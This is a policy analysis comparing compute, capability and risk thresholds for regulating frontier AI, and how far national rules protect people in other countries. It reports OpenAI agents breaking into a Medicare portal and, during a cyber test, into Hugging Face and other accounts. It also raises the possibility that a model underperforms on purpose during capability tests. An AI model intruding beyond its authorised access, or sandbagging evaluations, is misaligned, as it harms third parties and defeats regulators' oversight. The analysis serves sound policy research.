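| Yearly saving | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after three years | FLOP needed after three years to match a 10^26 model from the start | Time until 10^25 FLOP matches that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
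| 5-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 10^23 | 1 year |

At a tenfold annual saving in compute, a developer could after three years match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU starts to treat models as general-purpose. The last column indicates the size of the gap between the EU and California thresholds, which equals about two years of progress at a threefold annual saving and one year at a tenfold saving.

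Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows by a factor of about 2.7 over three years. Together with a threefold yearly saving, this would reduce the cost of a capability from $189 million to about $2.6 million in three years. Lowering the threshold to follow capability would bring in start-ups and universities, but raising it to spare them would leave out models as capable as the ones the law was originally aimed at.

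Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after training. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the Center for Data Innovation objects that much of their compute goes into this step. The extra compute can greatly increase dangerous capabilities. In one series of cyberattack tests, raising the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Transformer suggests that regulators could count this compute too. But the customer often decides how much to use on each task, so a developer has no single figure to report at release.

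These objections all concern how accurately a compute threshold identifies dangerous models. Two regulators who counted training compute in the same way would still agree on which models were above their shared threshold, but the threshold would become less accurate over time.

### Capability: similar words, different tests

Companies have written most existing capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. Their own comparison, from July 2026, covers three companies.

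| Domain | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities; a higher level covers well-hardened targets | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Biological weapons, lower level | Helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds |
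| Biological weapons, upper level | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work itself | None | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| Automated AI research | A generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | AI progress well above historical rates | Twice the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

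Two models released in April 2026 show what difference a cyber threshold makes. Both attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cyber risk, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result could not trigger any commitment under it, though Anthropic was free to take precautions anyway.

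The lower biological thresholds look much more alike. All three cover models that help people without great expertise or resources, but the companies still have trouble applying them. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its threshold as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold. It has also said that many models already give significant help if its upper threshold is read literally, but it does not think that reading captures the risk it has in mind. Two governments that adopted the same wording for a threshold could still disagree about most of the leading models.

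Something similar has already happened in EU privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment from anyone who processes data "on a large scale", but leaves member states to define that phrase. Heim and Koessler note that member states chose different thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues would replace the wording with a test. Their lowest cyber threshold applies to any model that completes the 32-step attack at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed harness (the software through which the model acts). This is far more precise than any company's wording, but two regulators could still reach different verdicts by chance. If a model's true completion rate is 20% and each regulator runs ten trials, each has an 11% chance of seeing no completions, so they disagree about 19% of the time. At a true rate of 5%, they disagree about 48%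 of the time.

Anterola and colleagues try to guard against this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But they use the Clopper–Pearson method, in which a single success always puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.3% for one success in ten trials), so the condition adds nothing. More trials would help. If each regulator ran 50, they would almost never disagree about the 20% model and would disagree about the 5% model 14% of the time.

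Other differences between tests matter at least as much:

- **What the regulator measures.** GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both got through about 22 of the 32 steps on average. A regulator that looked at average progress would rate them as equal, while one that counted completed attacks would find Mythos Preview three times as successful.
- **The set-up.** On CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, the best models solve about 20% of the full set of tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of them in OpenAI's own set-up.
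- **When the test takes place.** The UK's AI Security Institute first reported 3 completions in ten for Mythos Preview, and later 6. Chance could explain the difference, but so could a better set-up.

Joint testing by the international network of AI safety institutes can separate these causes. If several institutes run the same protocol on the same model, any remaining disagreement shows how far one country can rely on another's results.

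Even if every institute's capability tests agreed perfectly, capability thresholds would still have some problems that compute thresholds don't. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator can test a model's capabilities only after a developer has at least partly trained it, and that failing to find a capability does not prove the model lacks it. A developer could also make the model underperform on purpose, or conceivably the model could do so itself, and every institute might then get the same wrong answer.

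### Risk: one unit, many assumptions

A threshold in dollars or deaths would in principle let countries compare any two rules. Anterola and colleagues try to build one for cyberattacks with the formula E = N × P × h (attempts, success rate, harm per success). They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and estimate how much damage a given AI model would add to each.

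One of the ten is ransomware against large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, so the damage without AI is $100 billion. A model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten kinds of attack, the model adds $67.9 billion a year if it is available through a public interface. That figure is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the model is released.

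| Release | Factor for ransomware | Added harm from ransomware | Added harm from all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Internal use only | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

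Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion damage threshold in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. Only the totals for vetted access and internal use fall below it. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because the state laws refer to a single incident, while these are yearly totals, mostly from many small crimes.

The $500 billion damage figure comes from outside research, and the 60% comes from the test on the simulated network. Almost everything else is an assumption, as the paper openly states. It sets the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the damage adds up to $500 billion, and it has no measurements to support any of the release factors. It also assumes that AI does not help defenders.

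A regulator could defend other assumptions that give very different estimates of the harm from ransomware alone. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages of an attack, which gives 8.4% instead of 60% and lowers the added harm to $1.7 billion. They apply the 60% rate only to the additional attempts. If AI also helped existing attackers, raising their success rate from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. And if vetting customers cut exposure to 10% rather than 0.9%, the model would add $1.2 billion in harm through ransomware alone and still fail the $1 billion test.

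Their conclusion about public release is more robust. Even on the lowest estimate of worldwide cybercrime, public access adds $13.6 billion a year in harm. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the harm from low-skill attacks, the central estimate would still be $30.7 billion. To bring the harm under $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That percentage is a useful target for auditors, but there is no evidence that any existing safeguards achieve it.

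Anterola and colleagues use the network test as their cyber threshold. They do not derive it from these dollar figures, and they would keep it even if the harm estimates changed. So even here, countries would be sharing a capability threshold. The harm estimate helps explain why the capability matters and which kinds of release need the most scrutiny.

They propose no working threshold for biological weapons. There are statistics on cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all guesses. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Models already do very well on tests of the early stages, which mostly require information, but no test validated by several companies covers all six stages, including the physical, hands-on work.

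The stages' probabilities of success multiply, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planning stage succeeds 30% of the time without AI and 90% with it, and that the remaining stages together succeed 0.1% of the time. The chance of a successful attack rises from 0.03% to 0.09%. One regulator might call this a tripling of the risk and another an increase of 0.06 percentage points. Anterola and colleagues would want to see a clear improvement at the physical and hands-on stages before a threshold applied, but nobody has yet produced the estimates this would need. The closest are from a set of trials by Anthropic. In one, a model raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic gave no confidence interval, so the true factor might well have been 2 or more.

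For AI systems that automate AI research, the paper measures the speed of AI progress instead of estimating harm. A model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at five times the normal rate for at least three months. This is close to OpenAI's wording, and the paper shows that it is consistent with Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate for a year. Pushing progress to five times the normal rate adds four extra months of progress each month, so three months at that rate add twelve, the same as a year at twice the normal rate.

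They test this threshold on Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The model scored 161, 16 points more than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the 16.4 they treat as normal, so the model does not cross the threshold of five times the normal rate. The result depends on the period they chose as normal, because a normal rate below 8.7 points a year would have put the ratio above five. Anthropic also produced the scores itself, using a different selection of benchmarks from the public version of the index. Two regulators could agree on the baseline period and the benchmarks in advance, which makes this the easiest of the three thresholds to share. They could not tell from it whether AI had caused the acceleration, since a company that bought far more chips might speed up just as much.

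### Fixed, updated and relative thresholds

A compute threshold can be a fixed number that a regulator updates occasionally, as in all five jurisdictions that have one. It can also change automatically. For example, Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. A third option is to lower it every year as training becomes more efficient, so that it always corresponds to the same capability.

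Suppose three countries start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the largest training run is 10^26 FLOP, and each follows one of these rules. Every year, the largest run grows fourfold and efficiency improves threefold.

| Rule | At the start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, no update | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
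| Constant capability | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700, while the EU's and California's thresholds differ by a factor of ten. In the long run, the rule countries use to update their thresholds therefore matters much more than the number they start from.

A threshold relative to the largest run keeps the number of covered models small, which is what the Center for Data Innovation wants. But a model that can help someone build a weapon would eventually drop out of the law as rivals trained bigger ones, even though it would be just as dangerous. Developers would also find it hard to plan, since whether a new model is covered could depend on what competitors train in the meantime. And two countries would need to use the same figure for the largest run, which the company that trained the model may prefer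 to keep secret.

Lowering the threshold to keep capability constant fits better with a concern about catastrophic harm, but it would soon cover a great many small developers. It may also be stricter than necessary. Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency gain as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because defences may also improve. If they improve enough, the threshold could stay where it is or even rise.

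EU law gives the Commission reasons both to raise and to lower its compute threshold. Heim and Koessler infer from the legal test that the threshold should rise with the most advanced models, but the law also names algorithmic improvements as a reason for updating it, and those are an argument for lowering it. In the US, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. If the EU and the US started with a shared threshold, but the EU then raised its compute threshold to follow the largest models while the US kept to a fixed set of dangerous capabilities, their thresholds would differ from the first revision onwards.

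## How far do the harm and the protection cross borders?

A frontier model can harm people outside its developer's country. A company in one country may sell access to a customer in a second, who uses the model to attack a hospital in a third. Protection crosses borders too. If the first country makes the company screen its customers, the hospital is safer even if its own government does nothing. Economists call such effects on outsiders spillovers, and they limit what a country can achieve with its own threshold.

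### Four routes across a border

Most people use frontier models remotely, sending requests over the internet from anywhere to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. With remote access, the developer can at least monitor users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. A home-country rule requiring these precautions also protects people abroad, provided the developer applies them to foreign customers.

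Publishing a model's weights permanently removes most of these controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone can strip out the safeguards and run a copy on a private machine. One company's decision to publish therefore changes what people in every country can do. Some of them will use the model for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that such defences can be reused against millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

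Someone who steals the weights also gets a copy without working safeguards. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service that keeps the theft secret, so other countries would not know to prepare. The government of a country that could be harmed can do little to prevent the theft, because prevention depends on the developer's security, and therefore on the rules that apply where the developer keeps the weights.

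Accidents during testing can happen without a malicious customer or a thief. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned Australian organisations. The models also reached accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

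The known damage in Australia was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and his deputy called the impact relatively minor. The Medicare case is still better evidence about borders than the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, which mainly shows that a test can escape the developer's control. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an Australian threshold that applied only to models on sale in Australia would not have covered it.

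Australia also found out late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but the company did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. The American state laws set short reporting deadlines, but they would probably not have helped. They define reportable incidents narrowly, probably excluding a break-in that hurt nobody, and the reports go to state officials, who have no obvious duty to tell the Australian government.

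A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident also does little if the developer is slow to notice. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week to notice, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

How much one country's effort protects the others depends on how the efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the efforts of three countries and X is the protection they all get, the three rules are:

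- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃
- Best effort (Hirshleifer's "best shot"): X = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, however high the other walls are. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the same distinctions to countries. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, and smallpox eradication depended on the last country to stop transmission. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

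Suppose countries A, B and C make efforts of 8, 5 and 2 on some common scale.

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes an effort of 8, B 5 and C 2 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| A raises its effort to 10 | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| C raises its effort to 4 instead | 17 | 4 | 8 |

Extra effort by A achieves nothing under a weakest-link rule, and extra effort by C achieves nothing under a best-effort rule. The sum is the only rule under which it doesn't matter who does more.

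Publishing a dangerous model comes closest to the weakest-link case, in which the country with the laxest rules determines how well every country is protected. If developers in all three countries can build such a model, and C lets its developer publish, people in A and B face the same model as if their own governments had allowed it. A country with no developer near the frontier does not weaken that protection, however lax its rules.

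Cornes (2007) treats the weakest link and the best effort as extremes, and publication is probably an intermediate case in which every country's effort matters but the weakest country's matters most. Suppose countries A, B and C each have one developer that wants to publish, and their rules prevent this with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. Perfect enforcement in A would raise that chance only to 10%, whereas perfect enforcement in C would raise it to 40%.

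The harm from ordinary misuse by remote access, such as fraud, is more like a sum across countries. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts through services in each of countries A, B and C, whose safeguards block 80, 50 and 20 of them respectively. If blocked criminals give up, 150 of the 300 attempts succeed, and any country that blocks ten more reduces that total by ten. If everyone blocked in A and B tries again through C, which stops a fifth of them, the total rises to 254. The easier it is to switch services, the closer misuse comes to a weakest-link problem.

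The risk of testing accidents also adds up across developers, since each developer's tests create their own risk. The risk of theft depends mostly on the developer with the poorest security, at least when several developers hold similar models, because a thief can choose which one to target.

Shared evaluation science resembles the best-effort case, because once one institute has built a good test for dangerous capabilities, institutes elsewhere can use it. But Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, notes that without agreed methods, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore cannot simply reuse an evaluation prepared for the EU. He would standardise how evaluators report their results but let them use different methods, since one method may reveal a risk that another misses.

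The three rules also give countries different reasons to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to leave the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-effort rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Nobody can rely on someone else's effort when the smallest contribution sets the result, but under a best-effort rule everyone has a reason to wait for the leader. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that for goods close to the weakest-link type, countries can find arrangements that leave them better off and that they would keep to without outside enforcement.

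That is encouraging for an agreement on published models, but the paper assumes that all countries are alike. If a country's developer gains customers and influence by publishing, and most of the victims live elsewhere, that country may want a low level of protection even when it knows that every other country will get the same level.

### How long does a stricter threshold protect the country that sets it?

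Suppose country A requires strong safeguards for any model above some level of capability, and other countries require nothing. A's rule keeps that capability under control until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The protection therefore lasts about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI measured this lag for cyber capabilities in July 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. This lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

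Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models in general capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag was six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although the developer's own figures implied about two. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

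The lag matters mainly because defenders can use it to prepare. Suppose organisations in A fix 10% of their remaining vulnerable systems each month, starting when the closed model comes out.

| Estimate of the lag | Months | Vulnerable systems left when the open-weight model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures | 2 | 81% |
| General capability, lenient comparison | 4 | 66% |
| General capability, strict comparison | 6 | 53% |
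| General capability, including private tests | 8 | 43% |
| Cyber capability, July 2026 | 4–7 | 48–66% |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 | 48–53% |

At that pace, which is invented but not obviously pessimistic, about half of the systems would typically still be vulnerable. A's rule would still have some effect, because each new closed model would also exist only in guarded versions for a time. But the rule could not keep any particular capability out of reach for much more than half a year.

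The rule can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If A delays every release by three months for testing, and defenders get no access in the meantime, a lag of four to seven months leaves them one to four months. Giving defenders early access would avoid this. A delay might also lengthen the lag by slowing foreign developers who train on the outputs of A's models.

All these estimates are quite uncertain and may be too low or too high. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes withhold their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI's estimate may be slightly too high, because it did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested. AISI also tested only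 cyber capabilities, so its results do not support any conclusion about biological weapons. The lag does not apply when a closed model's weights are stolen, because the thief then has the model itself.

An average lag may also be the wrong figure for a threshold, because the relevant date is when an open-weight model crosses the same line. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights by 27 July 2026, completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One success is enough to cross the lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, had completed the attack in two of ten attempts, so an open-weight model was due to cross that threshold only about three months after GPT-5.5's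 release.

Yet Kimi K3 was well behind overall, completing 17 steps on average against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Two of those models completed the full attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3's one success is also weak evidence, because another ten attempts could easily produce none, and the threshold would then not apply.

If A's threshold is based on compute, the gap would not always close even if the other countries adopted it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's general index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which took roughly 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by a more speculative estimate. Kimi K2.5 is below even the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so if China had copied that threshold, only a separate capability test could have brought the model under the rule.

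### Protection without agreement: the Brussels effect

Companies sometimes apply a strict jurisdiction's rules to their products everywhere, which protects people in countries that never adopted them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU, and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she gives five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other places. Its rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. It must also be impractical or expensive for a company to make a separate version for the EU.

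The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $30 million a year to apply worldwide and $10 million to apply only in the EU, but keeping a separate European model costs another $40 million. Applying the safeguard worldwide is cheaper, at $30 million against $50 million. If the European version instead needs only a $2 million filter, a separate version is cheaper, at $12 million, and people elsewhere gain nothing. If the developer earns only $8 million a year from the EU, it does best to withhold the model there.

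Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They thought companies would probably extend parts of the EU's regime beyond Europe, especially large American technology companies whose products the Act would class as high-risk. They also observed that a separate version costs more if it has to diverge early in development. By this reasoning, EU duties that affect training or the security of the weights should spread readily beyond Europe, since a developer is unlikely to train a frontier model twice or guard only its European copies. But output filters can differ by country, and the EU's incident reports go to EU authorities.

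The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and their safety policies also apply outside Europe. But they had such policies before the EU's duties took effect, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a safety policy, so it is hard to tell how much of their conduct elsewhere is due to the EU. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it, though both must still comply with the Act. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, could not enforce the duties until August 2026, so most of this conduct came before any risk of a fine.

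Christoph expects EU rules to spread if one set of evaluations and documents costs companies less than a separate set for each country. He thinks they are more likely to spread to countries that import AI than to those that hope to build their own, which may accept a higher cost to develop local expertise.

Bradford describes a second kind of Brussels effect, in which other governments copy the EU's rules. This has not happened with the EU's compute threshold. South Korea and the three American states all chose 10^26.

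Meta has also clearly withheld models from EU companies. Its licence for Llama 4, an open-weight family released in April 2025, gives companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), though people in the EU may use products that other companies build on them. But companies have not usually responded by withdrawing. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), an article that criticises the Act for burdening American firms, reports that American-made chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Leaving Europe would therefore be expensive for American firms.

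Chinese chatbots account for 0.03% of the traffic. This figure understates the use of Chinese models because it leaves out people who run open-weight copies privately, but those copies may bring the developer no revenue. Losing the European market is therefore a weak threat to some of the developers that matter most under the weakest-link rule, including those of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Even if one of them withdrew from Europe, people there could still obtain its published weights.

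## When does one threshold for all do better than national ones?

A government that sets its own threshold has little reason to consider people abroad whom a stricter threshold would protect. Governments that set one together can take those people into account, but the threshold must then be the same in countries whose needs differ. Economists have studied this trade-off for more than fifty years, mostly to work out which level of government should provide services such as roads or pollution control.

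### Ignored spillovers against local fit

The economist Wallace Oates set out the basic result, the decentralisation theorem, in 1972. He compared letting each local government choose the level of a service that suits its own people with having a central government provide one level everywhere. If the central government has no cost advantage and the service benefits nobody outside the jurisdiction, the local governments do at least as well. If the service also benefits people elsewhere (a spillover), local governments provide too little of it, and the central government may do better.

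Suppose countries A and B each choose how strictly to regulate AI, on a common scale. If each considered only its own people, A would choose 6 and B would choose 4. But each country's rule also protects people in the other, and counting that benefit would make it worth setting both rules 2 units stricter. The best pair is then 8 and 6, and the best uniform level is 7. The table shows the loss, calculated as the squared distance from the best pair, added over both countries. It also includes a case where the countries differ more, with A choosing 8 and B choosing 2.

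| Case | National levels | Best pair | Best uniform level | Loss with national levels | Loss with uniform level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar countries, no spillover | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Similar countries, spillover | 6 and 4 | 8 and 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Different countries, no spillover | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Different countries, spillover | 8 and 2 | 10 and 4 | 7 | 8 | 18 |

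Uniformity only does harm when there are no spillovers. Spillovers of the same size make it beneficial for the similar countries but not for the different ones. Majone reaches the same conclusion about the EU, where each enlargement made the member states more varied and increased the drawbacks of common rules. He thinks those drawbacks may already outweigh the benefits.

The table assumes that governments would agree on the best uniform threshold, but they might settle on a laxer one. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that larger spillovers can weaken the case for centralisation in that situation, because people gain more from neighbours who would have done more on their own. Four of the five jurisdictions with a compute threshold use 10^26 FLOP, so a vote among them might well choose that level. The EU would then have to loosen its rule, and the more people elsewhere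 benefit from the EU's lower threshold, the more they would lose.

Similar countries could also harmonise thresholds among themselves. Majone applies the economist James Buchanan's theory of clubs, in which each new member reduces everyone's share of the joint costs but makes the common rule fit less well. Suppose a shared testing scheme costs $72 million a year, and the poor fit costs each member $2 million a year for every country in the group. Each member would then bear $30 million a year in a group of three, $24 million in a group of six and $30 million again in a group of twelve. The theory applies to benefits that a club can withhold from outsiders, such as recognition of test results, but not to protection from a published model.

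### What a central body would choose

In every row of the table, a central body could avoid any loss by setting a different level for each country. In *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, Besley and Coate (2003) therefore dropped Oates's assumption that central provision has to be uniform. They argue that the weakness of centralisation is how representatives from different places make decisions when everyone shares the cost.

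The model has two districts. Each citizen puts some weight on services in the other district and the rest on services at home. In one version, a single district's representative controls spending, and each district is equally likely to get that control. If citizens put 10% of the weight on the other district, the district in control gets 90% of the spending, though each district pays half the cost. If they put 40% on it, the split is 60 to 40. Larger spillovers make the outcome fairer because the representative in control cares more about the other district.

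In another version, the representatives cooperate and maximise their joint welfare. Voters then have a reason to elect someone who wants more spending than they do, since the other district will pay half of it. When both districts do this, spending is too high in both. So even if the districts are identical, separate decisions are better when spillovers are small. In Oates's analysis, central government is better for identical districts whenever there is any spillover.

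An international AI body would not normally pay for compliance out of a common budget, so the model only partly applies. But the costs of a strict threshold would fall mainly on the few countries with frontier developers. A majority could vote for a strict threshold at little cost to themselves if they had no such developers, or for a lax one that left others exposed if they did. Governments could also send delegates with more extreme views than their own to try to pull the compromise their way.

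A central body that sets a separate threshold for each country needs to know what suits each one, and governments have reasons to exaggerate their needs. A uniform threshold fits less well but leaves governments less to bargain over.

### The standard deviation rule

*Evaluating Tax Harmonization* (Hines, 2023) derives a simple test of whether harmonising corporate tax rates can help. Governments compete for investment by cutting their rates, and a common rate would stop this but would suit some countries better than others. The test uses the average amount by which competition has lowered tax rates, Δ, and the standard deviation of the rates that countries have chosen, σ, which measures how far those rates typically are from their average.

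The derivation goes through an intermediate arrangement in which every country adopts the observed average rate.

1. **From national rates to the average.** Each government has chosen the rate that suits it best given what the others do. A small move away from that rate costs it almost nothing, and the cost grows with the square of the distance. Averaged over all countries, the squared distance from the average rate is σ², so this step costs σ².
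2. **From the average to the best common rate.** Competition has lowered rates by Δ on average, so the best common rate is Δ above the observed average. The loss from being too low also grows with the square of the distance, so this step gains Δ².

The net gain from harmonising is therefore

Δ² − σ²

and it is positive only if competition has lowered rates by more than their standard deviation. Since the best common rate is the average plus Δ, it must also be at least the average plus σ if harmonising is worthwhile at all.

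Countries A and B fit this rule. With national levels of 6 and 4, the standard deviation is 1 and the shortfall is 2, so the net gain is 2² − 1² = 3 per country, or 6 in total. That equals the difference between the losses of 8 and 2 in the table. With levels of 8 and 2, the standard deviation is 3, and harmonising produces a net loss of 5 per country.

A and B are too lax because they ignore a spillover, not because they compete, but the calculation is the same. Hines measures Δ from the rate a government would choose if it knew that every other government would match it exactly. Such a government would also take into account the protection it got from the others' rules. For AI, Δ therefore includes the effects of both competition and ignored spillovers.

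In 2020, the average corporate tax rate across 178 countries and territories, weighted by GDP, was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. If an efficient common rate exists, it is therefore at least 30.4%, one standard deviation above the average. If competition had lowered rates by only 3 points, even the best common rate, 28.9%, would leave governments worse off overall, because 3² is less than 4.5². If it had lowered them by 6 points, a common rate of 31.9% would leave them better off overall.

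Governments rarely know Δ, the amount by which competition has lowered tax rates. Hines shows that if they are determined to harmonise anyway, the common rate most likely to leave them better off is the average of their current rates plus one standard deviation. That rate, 30.4%, helps whenever competition has lowered rates by more than 4.5 points, whereas rates of 28% and 36% help only if it has lowered them by about 6 points or more. Even when countries gain overall, some can end up worse off unless others compensate them.

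The simple rule assumes that governments do not respond to each other's rates. If each matches half of any change in the world average, the second step brings a smaller gain relative to the loss from the first. On Hines's figures, competition would need to have lowered rates by 6.7 percentage points, instead of 4.5, for a common rate to do better than national ones, and the lowest efficient common rate would be 32.6%.

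### Applying the rule to compute thresholds

Hines expects the same reasoning to hold for environmental and other business regulation in which governments compete, though he did not apply his rule to AI. For compute thresholds the direction is reversed, because a lower threshold is stricter and competition would push thresholds up. Thresholds differ by factors, so it also makes sense to work in powers of ten. On this scale 10^25 becomes 25, and a threshold ten times too high counts as much as one ten times too low.

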